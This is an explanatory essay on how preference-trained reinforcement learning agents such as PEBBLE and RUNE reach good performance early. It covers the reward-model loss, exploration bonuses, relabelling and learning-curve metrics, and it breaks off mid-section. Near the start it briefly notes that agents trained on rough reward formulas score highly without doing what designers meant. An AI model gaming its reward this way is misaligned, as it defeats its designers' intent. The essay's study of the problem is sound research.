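# Sample efficiency of learning from human feedback: how early preference-trained agents reach good performance

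## How an agent learns from comparisons, and what the learning costs

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. At each environment step, the agent receives a description of its situation (the state), takes an action, and gets back a new state and a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. An episode is one attempt at the task, and its return is the sum of the rewards from that attempt. Training adjusts the policy to increase the return.

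Reinforcement learning usually requires someone to write the reward as a formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples of tasks where it is unclear how to do this. If the formula is only rough, an agent will often find ways to score highly without doing what its designer meant. Preference-based reinforcement learning doesn't need this formula. A teacher compares two clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one, a neural network estimates the reward from many such choices, and the agent trains on that estimate.

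*Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) reviews methods from before 2017 in which experts compared whole episodes and the inferred reward was a weighted sum of features that researchers had coded by hand. Christiano and colleagues (2017) replaced the weighted sum with a deep neural network and whole episodes with short clips, which made much harder tasks possible. The review also notes that their method requires a great deal of practice by the agent and a great many answers from people. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) still describes existing methods as inefficient, especially in the early stages of learning.

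### The training loop

Christiano and colleagues maintain two networks, a policy and a reward model that estimates the reward for each step of behaviour. As the agent acts in its environment, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the total reward that the reward model predicts. Meanwhile, the system takes pairs of segments from the agent's behaviour and shows them to the teacher. A segment is a run of consecutive states and actions, shown in these experiments as one to two seconds of video. Each request to compare two segments is a query, and the teacher's answer is a label. The teacher can choose either segment, call it a tie, or answer "can't tell", in which case the system discards the pair. Supervised learning refits the reward model to the labels, the agent trains on the revised model, and its new behaviour supplies the next segments. The feedback budget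 is the total number of queries allowed in a run.

The first clips give the teacher little worth comparing, because the policy is random and the simulated robot twitches or falls over. Christiano and colleagues still collect a quarter of the labels in their robot experiments on clips from a random policy, because the agent needs some reward model before it can begin to improve. They then reduce the query rate in proportion to 2,000,000/(T + 2,000,000), where T is the number of training frames so far, so after two million frames the system queries the teacher half as often as at first. This schedule balances having a decent reward model early against saving some labels for behaviour the agent has not yet discovered.

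When Christiano and colleagues collected all of the teacher's comparisons at the start of training, the agent learned poorly. As the policy changes, the agent reaches states that appeared in none of the early clips, and the reward model's predictions for those states are unreliable. In the video game Pong, an agent trained only on early labels sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

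### From choices to a reward

The reward model outputs a number for each step, but the teacher only ever supplies choices between clips. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects the two. Write R(A) for the sum of the reward model's outputs over segment A, and R(B) for the sum over segment B. The predicted probability that the teacher prefers A is then

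P(A over B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

Suppose the outputs sum to 2 over A and to 1 over B. The predicted probability that the person prefers A is then exp 2 / (exp 2 + exp 1), or about 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) = 0.73. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, using the difference between two players' ratings to estimate how likely one is to beat the other.

Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters to make the labels as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the cross-entropy loss

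loss = − Σ [ μ(A) log P(A over B) + μ(B) log P(B over A) ]

where the sum runs over all labelled pairs. If the teacher chose A, μ(A) is 1 and μ(B) is 0; for a tie both are 0.5. In the example, a teacher who picks A produces a loss of 0.31, and a teacher who picks B a loss of 1.31. The size of the correction differs too. The slope of the loss with respect to R(A) is the predicted probability minus μ(A), which comes to −0.27 if the teacher picks A and 0.73 if the teacher picks B. An answer that the model already expected therefore changes it much less than a surprising one, and a query can be nearly wasted if its answer was never in doubt.

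People also make mistakes, so Christiano and colleagues assume a 10% chance that the teacher answers at random, however obvious the comparison. This lowers the 0.73 in the example to about 0.71.

Two features of this set-up limit what the reward model can learn from a label. First, only the difference between the sums matters. Totals of 102 and 101 give the same probability, 0.73, as totals of 2 and 1, so no number of comparisons between clips of equal length can determine the reward's zero point. Christiano and colleagues handle this by rescaling the outputs to a mean of zero and a constant spread. The second, more serious limit is that the label applies to the whole clip. In the robot experiments a clip lasts 1.5 seconds, or 15 to 60 steps depending on the task, and the label doesn't show which of those steps led to the preference. Abdelkareem and colleagues list this as a general challenge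 for methods that compare stretches of behaviour. The reward model can identify the steps that mattered only if similar ones appear in many different comparisons.

### On-policy and off-policy learning

Once there is a reward model, any reinforcement learning algorithm can train the agent on it, but the choice has a large effect on how much practice the agent needs. On-policy algorithms learn from experience that the current policy has just produced, then discard it after an update and collect more. Off-policy algorithms keep past experience in a replay buffer and reuse it, so one environment step can contribute to many updates. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for preference-based methods, includes pseudocode that covers both kinds, with a single line that empties the buffer if the algorithm is on-policy.

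Reusing past experience reduces the amount of new data an agent needs. Yu, Quillen and colleagues (2019) found in *Meta-World* that soft actor-critic, a widely used off-policy algorithm, learned a set of robot-arm tasks from substantially less data than on-policy algorithms did. Christiano and colleagues nonetheless used on-policy algorithms because their reward kept changing.

When the reward function is learned, the rewards stored in soft actor-critic's replay buffer can become outdated. Soft actor-critic trains an extra network, the critic, to predict the return that will follow from taking a given action in a given state. For each step in the buffer, the critic's training target is the stored reward plus a discounted estimate of what comes after (and a bonus for keeping the policy varied). A stored reward stays accurate if the reward function is fixed, but may not if the function changes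 as new labels arrive. For example, the first version of the reward model might give 0.8 to a step in which the robot lurches forward and falls. After another 200 labels, the model might give the same step 0.1, but the buffer would still hold 0.8. The critic then learns from the rewards of several outdated models at once, and it can steer the policy back towards behaviour that the teacher has since rejected.

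*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), an off-policy method that is a standard baseline in later work, deals with the instability by recomputing the stored rewards every time the reward model changes. Lee, Smith and Abbeel also argue that an agent that needs more experience to improve will need supervision for longer, so wasted practice and wasted questions are connected.

Off-policy learning is different from offline learning, in which the agent trains on a fixed set of recordings and never acts for itself. Papers sometimes confuse the two. Abdelkareem and colleagues, for instance, classify soft actor-critic, which is off-policy, as an "offline" method.

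### The standard tests

Most of the usual tests come from two collections of simulated tasks, both of which run on the physics engine MuJoCo. One of them, the DeepMind Control Suite, includes the locomotion tasks. Its rewards lie between 0 and 1 at every step, and evaluation episodes last 1,000 steps, so returns range from 0 to 1,000. *dm_control* (2020), the paper that documents the suite, says that a perfect 1,000 is not usually achievable but that anything below 800 is clearly sub-optimal.

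Three of the suite's robots recur constantly. The cheetah is a two-legged runner confined to a vertical plane. Its reward is its forward speed in metres per second divided by ten, capped at 1, so a cheetah that held a steady six metres per second would score 600. The walker is also two-legged and confined to a plane, and its walking task rewards an upright torso, sufficient height and forward speed. The quadruped is harder to control, with twelve actuators against six for each of the others. According to *The Laplacian Keyboard* (2026), its walking reward multiplies a term for uprightness by a term for speed, so a quadruped sliding along on its back earns very little.

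Meta-World, the benchmark of Yu and colleagues, has fifty manipulation tasks for one simulated robot arm. In the button press task, the arm presses a button, and in sweep into, it sweeps a puck into a hole. The benchmark scores policies by success rate, the share of episodes in which the arm achieves the goal, typically by bringing the object within a few centimetres of its target. Yu and colleagues chose this measure because the size of the reward is a poor guide to whether a policy works. The reward has separate components for reaching, grasping and placing, so an arm that only hovers beside the puck can still earn some reward.

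Success rates from different papers may not be directly comparable. *Chunking the Critic* (2025) counts an episode as successful only if the condition holds at the last step, so an episode fails if the arm sweeps the puck in and then knocks it out again. *PAWS* (2026) uses a modified version of the tasks that randomises goals and starting positions and includes the target in what the agent observes. *Meta-World+* (2025) is an attempt to standardise the benchmark.

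In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues chose to test preference-based learning on walking with the walker and the quadruped, and on the button press and sweep into tasks with a robot arm. They gave the off-policy method 500 to 2,000 queries for the walking tasks, but 10,000 or 20,000 for the arm tasks. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) still tests on all three robots, and *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) trains the walker with 500 to 5,000 queries.

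Very few of these labels come from people. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds per query on average. At that speed, 20,000 labels would take one person 17 to 28 hours, and the benchmark calls for ten runs of each setting. Researchers therefore mostly use a scripted teacher, a program that adds up the true reward (the benchmark's own reward function, hidden from the agent) over each segment and picks the segment with the larger sum. Its answers are immediate and free. The true reward also lets researchers score the agent exactly and train a reference agent, which uses the same learning algorithm directly on the true reward. Comparing the two agents shows how much performance they lose by learning from comparisons. In the 2017 robot tasks, agents trained on 700 labels nearly matched their reference agents. But a program that never hesitates or errs is a poor stand-in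 for a person, so *B-Pref* adds scripted teachers with deliberate faults.

### Environment steps, queries and human time

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a short public account of the same work, describes teaching a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. The evaluator answered about 900 queries, which took less than an hour of the evaluator's time, while the agent accumulated about 70 hours of simulated practice. This imbalance is typical of the method. According to the published abstract of Christiano and colleagues' paper, the agent received feedback on about 0.1% of its interactions.

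Christiano and colleagues also calculated what it cost to train an agent on the Atari video games. Training took about a day on a machine rented for roughly $700 a month, or about $25 per run. Each run used around 5,000 labels, which took about five hours to produce and cost $36 at the US minimum wage. Labelling and computing cost about the same, and they concluded that reducing the number of labels further was already bringing diminishing returns.

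I̶t̶ ̶

That conclusion assumes a fast simulator and a teacher who needs no expertise. Nabail and colleagues point to the opposite case, unsafe environments where each interaction is costly or risky. Seventy hours of practice is little for a simulated robot, but a physical robot would spend a good part of that time falling.

Papers usually report two of the costs. Step efficiency, which most papers call sample efficiency, is performance per environment step, and feedback efficiency is performance per query. Human time tends to go unreported on the assumption that it rises and falls with the number of queries, but it can also depend on the length of the clips. Christiano and colleagues found that people needed some time to understand even a very short clip, and that beyond a certain length, judging time grew roughly in line with clip length. Longer clips were more helpful per query but less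 helpful per frame. They collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier work that had asked about whole episodes, using less than ten times the human time.

An invented example shows how far measures of human effort and practice can diverge. Three methods all bring the walker to a return of 800. Methods A and B use short clips that take four seconds to judge, while method C uses longer ones that take sixteen. The last column gives the practice time on a physical robot that acts twenty times a second.

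| Method | Environment steps | Queries | Human time | Robot time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500,000 | 1,000 | 67 minutes | 7 hours |
| B | 1,000,000 | 500 | 33 minutes | 14 hours |
| C | 500,000 | 500 | 133 minutes | 7 hours |

C does at least as well as A and B on the two measures that papers report, but it takes twice as much of the teacher's time as A and four times as much as B. The choice between A and B depends on where the agent trains. In a fast simulator, B is better because it halves the labelling and its extra half a million steps take very little time. On the physical robot, B saves the teacher 34 minutes but adds seven hours of wear on the machine.

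## What it means to reach good performance early

All three methods in the table above reached a return of 800, so comparing them only required counting the environment steps or queries each one used. In practice, agents rarely end with the same return. One may improve quickly and then stall, while another starts slowly and ends up better. Which of them "learns faster" depends on how the researcher scores the learning curve, the plot of return against environment steps or queries.

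To draw the curve, researchers test the current policy at regular checkpoints during training. For example, *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (Pleiss, Harrison and Schiffer, 2026) tests each agent 100 times in a run and averages the results of five episodes each time. Researchers often normalise the returns so that a random agent scores 0 and some standard of good performance scores 1. For a preference-trained agent, the natural standard is the reference agent, although some agents outperform it.

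Take two invented agents, A and B, with five checkpoints each. B queries its teacher a quarter as often as A does.

| Environment steps | Return of A | Return of B | Queries used by A | Queries used by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 200 | 50 |
| 400,000 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 400 | 100 |
| 600,000 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 600 | 150 |
| 800,000 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 800 | 200 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1,000 | 250 |

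### Return at a fixed step, and the initial advantage

The simplest score is the return at a step count fixed in advance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) describes a common convention of reporting returns at 100,000 and 500,000 steps on the DeepMind Control Suite. In the example, A leads by 0.4 at 200,000 steps, the two are level at 600,000, and B leads by 0.3 at a million. Each of these results is accurate, but the other two can't be inferred from it. Reporting both an early and a late return at least shows whether the order changes between them.

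A score reported for a given training step also has to be measured at that step. Agarwal and colleagues found that the published results for CURL, a method for learning Atari games from little practice, were the best of ten evaluations during training. When they scored an older method, DER, the same way, it far exceeded CURL's published figures. Because evaluations are noisy and performance can fall during training, the best of ten scores usually overstates the agent's performance at the stated step.

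The initial advantage, or jumpstart, is the gap in performance between two agents at the start. The measure comes from research on transfer, where an agent starts a new task with something it learned on an earlier one. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) defines it as the increase in initial performance from transfer, and *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) still lists it as a useful measure. Strictly, it should be measured at step zero, before any training on the new task. Agents A and B would probably tie there at about 0 if both began with random policies, so A's lead of 0.4 at the first checkpoint is already a result of learning.

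An agent with a head start got it from earlier training, which may not appear on the learning curve. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* separates weak transfer, which leaves the earlier training out, from strong transfer, which shifts the curve to the right to include it. The difference can be large. The method in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022) starts from a reward model trained on similar tasks, and it matched PEBBLE with a twentieth of the feedback. A laboratory that already has data from similar tasks would benefit from that reduction, but one that first has to collect the data should include that work in the comparison.

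### Steps or queries to a threshold

A threshold measure turns the question round and asks how long the agent takes to reach a given return. Write R(t) for the return after t steps and τ for the threshold. The score is then

T(τ) = min { t : R(t) ≥ τ }

or infinity if the agent never gets there. A reaches 0.5 at 200,000 steps and B at 600,000. Both reach 0.7 at 600,000. Only B reaches 0.9, at 800,000. So a researcher who picks the threshold after seeing the curves can pick the winner too. *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey, makes a related point, that the same measure can capture different abilities depending on how high the threshold is. It is safer to take the threshold from the task, such as the 800 below which a Control Suite return is clearly sub-optimal.

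The measure also depends on how far apart the checkpoints are. B might have passed 0.5 at 420,000 steps or at 590,000, and the table would be the same. An agent can also pass the threshold on a single lucky test and then fall back below it.

Agents that never reach the threshold are harder to summarize, because an infinite time has no useful average. Averaging only the successes can mislead. *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation* (Diaz, 2026) gives an example in which one system completes five tasks in 2, 11, 11, 11 and 1 steps, an average of 7.2. Another completes the first four in 1, 10, 10 and 10 steps and fails the fifth, so its average over its successes is 7.75. The first system looks more reliable and faster, but the second was faster on all four tasks that both completed, where the averages are 8.75 and 7.75. The example counts steps within a task, but the same problem arises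 when averaging training times across runs if some never reach the threshold.

To avoid choosing a single threshold, Diaz proposes recording which system reaches each level of return first. On the two learning curves, A is first for levels from 0.1 to 0.6 and B for levels from 0.7 to 1.0, with ties elsewhere, so A wins by 0.5 to 0.3 of the range. A second rule in the same paper uses only the highest level at which the two differ, and B wins by that rule.

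### Area under the curve

The most common single number for the whole of training is the normalised area under the learning curve, often written AUC. Korniak, Czarnecki and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?*, compute it as the mean of the normalised returns at K equally spaced checkpoints:

normalised AUC = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_K) / K

For A this is (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.7 + 0.7) / 5 = 0.64. For B it is (0.1 + 0.3 + 0.7 + 0.9 + 1.0) / 5 = 0.60. A has the larger area, although B finishes 0.3 higher. *AltNet* (2025) instead joins the checkpoints with straight lines, measures the area underneath and divides by the number of training steps. This trapezoidal formula gives the first and last checkpoints half the weight of the others. It yields 0.65 for A and 0.61 for B, so the choice of formula makes little difference here.

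Either way, the area is roughly the average return over training. Korniak and colleagues relate it to cumulative regret, the total return an agent loses during learning by not yet behaving as well as it could. If the best possible normalised return is 1, an area of 0.64 means an average loss of 0.36 per checkpoint.

The area depends heavily on when the study ends. If it ended at the third checkpoint, A's area would be 0.60 and B's 0.37, with equal latest returns, and a reader would reasonably conclude that A learns much faster and performs just as well at the end. If it ran for a sixth checkpoint, with both agents holding their final level, B would overtake A, 0.67 to 0.65, because its slow start would count for less over a longer run.

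It also depends on what counts as 1. Pleiss and colleagues score each checkpoint as

max( 0, (R − R_random) / (R_best − R_random) )

where R is the raw return, R_random is the return of a random agent and R_best is the highest return that any algorithm in the study achieved. Clipping at zero means that an agent that does worse than random early on loses nothing extra for it. Dividing by the best return in the study ties each agent's score to its competitors. If A's only rival had also levelled off at 0.7, A's area would be 0.91 instead of 0.64, with no change in A. Korniak and colleagues use fixed constants from the benchmark instead (a return of 700 counts as 1 when a simulated humanoid walks), which makes scores easier to carry from one paper to another.

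Percentage gains in area need particular care because the same absolute gain is a larger percentage of a smaller baseline. Pleiss and colleagues' method raises the area from 0.201 to 0.361 on the Atari game Qbert and from 0.035 to 0.193 on Bowling. Both improvements are about 0.16, but the first is a gain of 79% and the second is a gain of 447%.

A larger area under the learning curve doesn't prove that an agent improved faster at the start. On twenty humanoid tasks, the replay method that Korniak and colleagues recommend increased the area by 12.9% and final performance by about 20%, so some of the gain in area must have come from the later part of the curve.

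Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026) also use this measure in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, defining learning efficiency as the area under the curve of return against environment steps. They compare their algorithm with an earlier one on thirteen simulated tasks, with ten runs of each. They call theirs significantly more efficient because its confidence interval was above the earlier algorithm's or overlapped it on twelve of the tasks. The evidence is weaker than "significantly" suggests, because they count overlaps as support.

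### The optimality gap

Agarwal and colleagues proposed the optimality gap for cases where some level of performance is good enough. It is the average amount by which scores fall short of a target, usually 1:

optimality gap = average of max( 0, 1 − score )

A lower gap is better, and an agent gets no credit for exceeding the target. In its original form, the gap doesn't measure speed, because each run contributes one score, usually from tests after training. On final returns, A has a gap of 0.3 and B has a gap of 0.

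The gap becomes a measure of speed if the scores come from every checkpoint. With a target of 1, A's gap is 0.36 and B's is 0.40. Each equals 1 minus the area, because neither agent exceeds 1. This is no longer true when the target is lower. Suppose the user needs a return of only 0.7. A falls short by 0.2 and 0.1 at the first two checkpoints and B by 0.6 and 0.4, so their gaps are 0.06 and 0.20. B's climb from 0.7 to 1.0 no longer compensates for its slow start. With a modest target, the gap is therefore closer than the area to a pure measure of early learning, but it leaves out any differences above the target.

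Colaço Carr and colleagues define the optimality gap differently, as the largest margin by which any other policy would be preferred to the one being evaluated. The gap is zero only for an optimal policy. Figures based on the two definitions cannot be compared.

### Counting in steps or in queries

So far the horizontal axis has been environment steps. On that axis A reaches 0.5 first, at 200,000 steps against B's 600,000. But A has used 200 queries by then, and B needs only 150 to pass the same level. At 200 queries, A is at 0.5 and B is at 0.9. The larger area under the curve also switches from A to B when the axis is queries. If both curves start at zero and rise in straight lines between checkpoints, the area over the first 200 queries is 0.39 for B and 0.25 for A. Measured in queries, the same run of A is slower than B at every threshold above 0.1.

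Comparing agents by number of queries is also complicated, because agents usually keep training after the feedback budget runs out. The method of Nabail and colleagues, for instance, has separate limits for steps and queries. While queries remain, it plans ahead and favours actions whose outcome is both promising and uncertain. Once they run out, it switches to the policy it has learned. On a plot of performance against queries, everything after the switch falls on one vertical line. A fair comparison by queries must therefore also include the number of steps each agent took.

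### Telling the agent why

*Tell me why* (Karalus, 2024) is a preference-based study aimed directly at speeding up early learning. The teacher chooses the better of two segments as usual, but also marks the time steps in both that mattered to the choice. If a walking robot stumbles halfway through a segment, the teacher can mark the stumble.

To use the marks, Karalus measures how sensitive the reward model is to each step. The program makes 16 slightly altered copies of the segment, calculates how strongly small changes in the state and action would move the predicted reward, and averages the results. This gives one sensitivity value per step, which should be high where the teacher left a mark and low elsewhere. The reward model then minimises three terms together:

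total loss = preference loss + 0.25 × annotation loss + 0.23 × structural loss

The preference loss is the usual cross-entropy on the teacher's choices. The annotation loss is a second cross-entropy, between the sensitivity values (rescaled to lie between 0 and 1) and the marks. The structural loss is the sum of the sensitivity values. It pushes the model to rely on few steps, on the assumption that people usually mention only a few steps in their explanations. The marks don't show whether a step was good or bad, so the reward model still has to learn that from the choices.

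Karalus added this to PEBBLE and compared it with plain PEBBLE on three simulated robots: a walker, a cheetah and a one-legged hopper. Each condition had ten runs, each with 2 million training steps and 700 comparisons. Karalus tested the agents for five episodes every 10,000 steps, which gave 200 points on each learning curve. Karalus tuned the shared settings only briefly and only on plain PEBBLE, which if anything favours the baseline.

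When the teacher made no mistakes, the average curve was higher with marks for all three robots. But the confidence intervals overlapped for the walker and the cheetah, and Karalus claims a conclusive improvement only for the hopper. Overlap doesn't show that the marks made no difference. In such cases, Agarwal and colleagues recommend computing a confidence interval for the difference between the two methods, and give an example where an improvement that was unclear with 5 to 15 runs became clear with more. They also found that intervals for a single Atari game were often too narrow even with 30 runs, so ten runs leave some doubt about the hopper too.

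Both methods eventually converged to the same return, so comparing final performance would have shown no difference. Karalus therefore used the optimality gap as the main measure, to condense learning speed into one number. The gap must cover the whole run here, since gaps calculated from equal final returns would also be equal. Karalus then repeated the comparison with the faulty scripted teachers from *B-Pref*. In quite a few cases, the intervals for the gap no longer overlapped, and the marks either helped or did no harm.

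It is less clear how much effort this would save a human teacher. Both methods used 700 comparisons, but marking steps takes longer than picking a clip. Karalus acknowledges the extra mental effort and argues that faster learning reduces the total amount of human interaction. The experiment didn't test that, because it never gave the method with marks fewer comparisons than the other method. The marks were also unusually good, because a program extracted them from a policy that had already learned the task. A person watching the robot may be much less exact about which of fifty steps mattered.

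### When early performance matters more than final performance

If an agent trains in a cheap simulator and only the finished policy goes into use, its early returns have almost no value. B is then the better choice, provided there is time to train it. Over the first million steps, B's returns at the five checkpoints total 3.0, against 3.2 for A. In use, B would gain 0.3 on A every further 200,000 steps, making up the difference within the first 200,000 of those steps.

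Early performance matters more when poor behaviour during training does damage, because a high final return can't undo an early collision. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023) adapts the early measures to this case by tracking the expected cost of unsafe behaviour instead of reward. The safety jump-start is how much closer an agent is to the safety limit in its first episodes than an agent learning from scratch, and the time to safety is the number of interactions before it stays within the limit. The returns of A and B don't show which agent is safer, since a return of 0.5 could come from a robot that walks slowly or from one that runs and often falls.

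The reward an agent earns early in training also matters if it learns while doing its job. Theoretical work usually measures this by regret. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also measures how far the algorithm's final policy falls short of the best one, because doing well while learning and producing a good policy at the end are different goals. Lowering regret can also take more of the teacher's time. *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (2023) presents an algorithm that queries the teacher only when it is very uncertain which of two trajectories the teacher would prefer, and proves that its balance between regret and queries is close to the best possible.

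Karalus argues that early performance matters in learning from people because the teacher is present mainly in the early phase. If the agent is still falling over when the query budget runs out, the teacher never gets to compare different ways of walking and indicate which is better.

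## Gathering and reusing early experience

An agent can easily use up its first queries on clips of itself falling over. A random policy reaches few states, so the clips look much alike, and the reward model learns from the teacher's answer only that one way of falling is slightly better than another. Lee and colleagues designed PEBBLE to address this problem. They argue that earlier methods needed many queries to make any progress because the first queries covered so few states and were so hard to judge.

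People also answer these queries less reliably. In *S-EPOA*, Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) asked people to compare clips on tasks such as making the cheetah run as fast as possible, and checked the answers against the true reward. The closer the two clips' returns were, the more often people picked the wrong one. Experiments with a scripted teacher don't show this difficulty, because the teacher can rank two nearly identical clips without error.

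Even a correct answer about which of two clips is better carries at most one bit of information. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) estimate that a person comparing clips supplies only a few hundred bits an hour, so it is worth some effort to show that person clips that differ in ways that matter.

### Exploring before the first query

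PEBBLE delays the first query. For 10,000 environment steps, the agent trains on a bonus that is higher in states unlike those it has already visited. The aim is to maximise the entropy of the visited states,

H(s) = −E[ log p(s) ]

where p(s) is the density of visits around state s. Entropy is low if the agent stays in a few similar states and high if its visits are spread out.

Estimating p(s) directly is impractical when the state has many dimensions, so PEBBLE uses distances instead. Let d be the distance from s to its k-th nearest neighbour among the N states in the replay buffer. A ball of radius d around s then holds about k of those states. Its volume is c·d^q, where q is the number of dimensions and c is a constant. The density is therefore roughly k / (N·c·d^q), which gives

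−log p(s) ≈ q log d + log(N·c / k)

Among states compared at the same moment, only d varies. Dropping the constants leaves the exploration bonus:

bonus(s) = log d

A state whose k-th nearest neighbour is 0.5 away gets a bonus of −0.69, and one whose k-th nearest neighbour is 2 away gets 0.69. If the agent keeps returning to the same region, the visited states there become more closely packed and the bonus falls, so the agent has to move on. Lee and colleagues also divide the bonus by a running estimate of its standard deviation to keep its scale steady.

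At the end of this phase the policy has not yet learned anything about the task, but the robot moves through a wider range of states, and the first queries compare those movements. Many later methods start the same way, though *S-EPOA* does not. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025) still uses the bonus, with an on-policy algorithm.

Mu and colleagues object that visiting many states doesn't guarantee behaviours that a person can tell apart. Their agent learns a set of distinct skills instead. The policy receives an extra input z, which selects the skill, and the exploration bonus becomes

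bonus(s, z) = log q(s | z) − log p(s)

where q(s | z) estimates how likely skill z is to visit state s. The first term rewards states typical of the current skill and the second rewards states that are rare overall, so the skills grow apart. With five runs per task, this agent outperformed PEBBLE and several of its successors on most of the tasks. However, Mu and colleagues also changed how the agent chooses its queries, so pre-training can't take all the credit. Their scripted teacher answered at random when two trajectories had similar returns. That is a reasonable imitation of a person, but it also favours a method built to compare distinct behaviours.

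### Relabelling old experience

After pre-training, PEBBLE alternates between querying the teacher and training the agent. On the walker and the cheetah, it queries the teacher every 20,000 steps and uses a tenth of the query budget each time, or 140 queries out of 1,400. On the quadruped, each session uses a twentieth of the budget. The budget therefore runs out after about 200,000 steps on the walker and the cheetah, and 400,000 on the quadruped.

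PEBBLE recomputes the rewards in its replay buffer after each feedback session because many of them would otherwise be out of date. The first 10,000 steps would have only the exploration bonus, which is unrelated to the task. Small reward errors matter because the critic adds them up over time. PEBBLE discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step, so if an outdated model overestimates the reward for some behaviour by 0.1 per step, the critic can overestimate the value of a policy that keeps repeating that behaviour by as much as 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10.

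Only the stored rewards go out of date; the states and actions are still valid because the robot's physics hasn't changed. Relabelling the old steps with new rewards takes some computation but no environment steps or queries, so a label given at step 150,000 can change what the agent learns from a stumble at step 5,000.

Relabelling also makes the steps collected during exploration usable as training data for the task. An on-policy agent can start from the policy learned during exploration, but it can't keep learning from the steps that produced that policy.

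### PEBBLE's results

Lee and colleagues ran each experiment ten times and included the 10,000 pre-training steps in every learning curve, so the comparison counts PEBBLE's exploration. Their baseline, Preference PPO, is a version of Christiano and colleagues' method with a newer on-policy algorithm. On the cheetah, walker and quadruped, the baseline received 1,400 or 2,100 queries and PEBBLE received 400, 700 or 1,400. PEBBLE matched its reference agent on all three robots with 1,400 queries, while Preference PPO fell short of its own.

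PEBBLE uses soft actor-critic, which tends to learn from fewer steps than on-policy algorithms whatever the reward. That alone could explain a gap between the two methods' raw curves. PEBBLE's smaller shortfall relative to the reference agents is better evidence that it gets more out of its labels, though part of the advantage may come from its different rule for choosing queries.

PEBBLE also matched its reference agent on six robot-arm tasks, but with many more queries. Lee and colleagues used 2,500 to 10,000 queries on four of the tasks and 25,000 or 50,000 on the other two, Sweep Into and Drawer Open. At three to five seconds per query, answering 50,000 would take a person 42 to 69 hours.

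To separate the effects of relabelling and pre-training, Lee and colleagues added them in turn on the walking quadruped, with 1,400 queries and ten runs. Relabelling improved performance substantially. Adding pre-training made the agent learn faster and raised its final return, which they attribute to a better reward model learned from more varied clips. Pre-training is therefore the part with a clear effect on early speed, while the benefit of relabelling probably builds up during training, since without it the buffer would mix rewards from more and more outdated models. These results come from a single task, but pre-training also improved Preference PPO on the quadruped and the walker, so it can help even an agent that doesn't reuse its experience.

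An agent can lose its head start from pre-training. PEBBLE keeps the policy from the exploration phase but resets the critic. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports that performance dropped sharply after this reset on the walker and the quadruped when 30% of the labels were wrong. The new critic learns from a faulty reward model and pulls the policy away from what the policy had already learned. Keeping the critic and pre-training the reward model made the drop smaller and the recovery faster.

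### Exploring while the teacher answers

Once queries begin, plain PEBBLE trains the agent only on the predicted reward, apart from soft actor-critic's usual bonus for keeping the policy varied. A low predicted reward may reflect the teacher's preferences, or it may be an extrapolation to behaviour that no label has covered. An agent that always follows the prediction may never collect the experience needed to distinguish the two cases.

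Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, reward the agent for going where the reward model is unsure. Their method, RUNE, trains three reward models on the same labels from different random starting values. The agent's reward is

total reward = mean of the three predictions + β × their standard deviation

Suppose the models predict 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for one action. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.24, so adding the standard deviation at its initial weight of β = 0.05 gives a total of 0.512. The agent would prefer this action to one that all three models rate at 0.505. The bonus can make the agent choose an action the models disagree about when predicted rewards are close, but it rarely changes the choice when they clearly differ.

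The bonus shrinks as new labels bring the models into agreement, and β decays as well:

β = 0.05 × (1 − ρ)^t

where t is the number of training steps. With ρ = 0.0001, one of three values that Liang and colleagues tried, the weight halves about every 6,900 steps and is below 1% of its initial value after 50,000. At that setting, the bonus affects almost nothing but early learning.

Liang and colleagues added RUNE to PEBBLE on robot-arm tasks and compared it with three other bonuses. The first was the nearest-neighbour bonus, continued throughout training. The second rewarded the prediction errors of a learned model of the environment, and the third rewarded disagreement between several such models. All four bonuses made PEBBLE learn from fewer steps, and RUNE helped most. Liang and colleagues tuned the decay rate for each bonus and reported the best result, which gave the bonuses an advantage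 that plain PEBBLE couldn't have.

RUNE also improved final success rates, from 0.80 to 1.00 on sweep into with 10,000 queries and from 0.64 to 0.80 on door unlock with 2,500. These gains are uncertain because each average covers only five runs. PEBBLE's 0.80 on sweep into has a standard deviation of 0.40, exactly what four perfect runs and one complete failure would give, so a single failed run could account for the whole improvement on that task.

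A reward model can be uncertain about many places that have nothing to do with the task. Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SENIOR*, therefore direct the agent to positions that are common in the preference data but that it has rarely visited. They estimate two densities for each position p of the robot's gripper, one from the preference data and one from the agent's own experience, and base the bonus on the ratio

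g(p) = preference density at p / visit density at p

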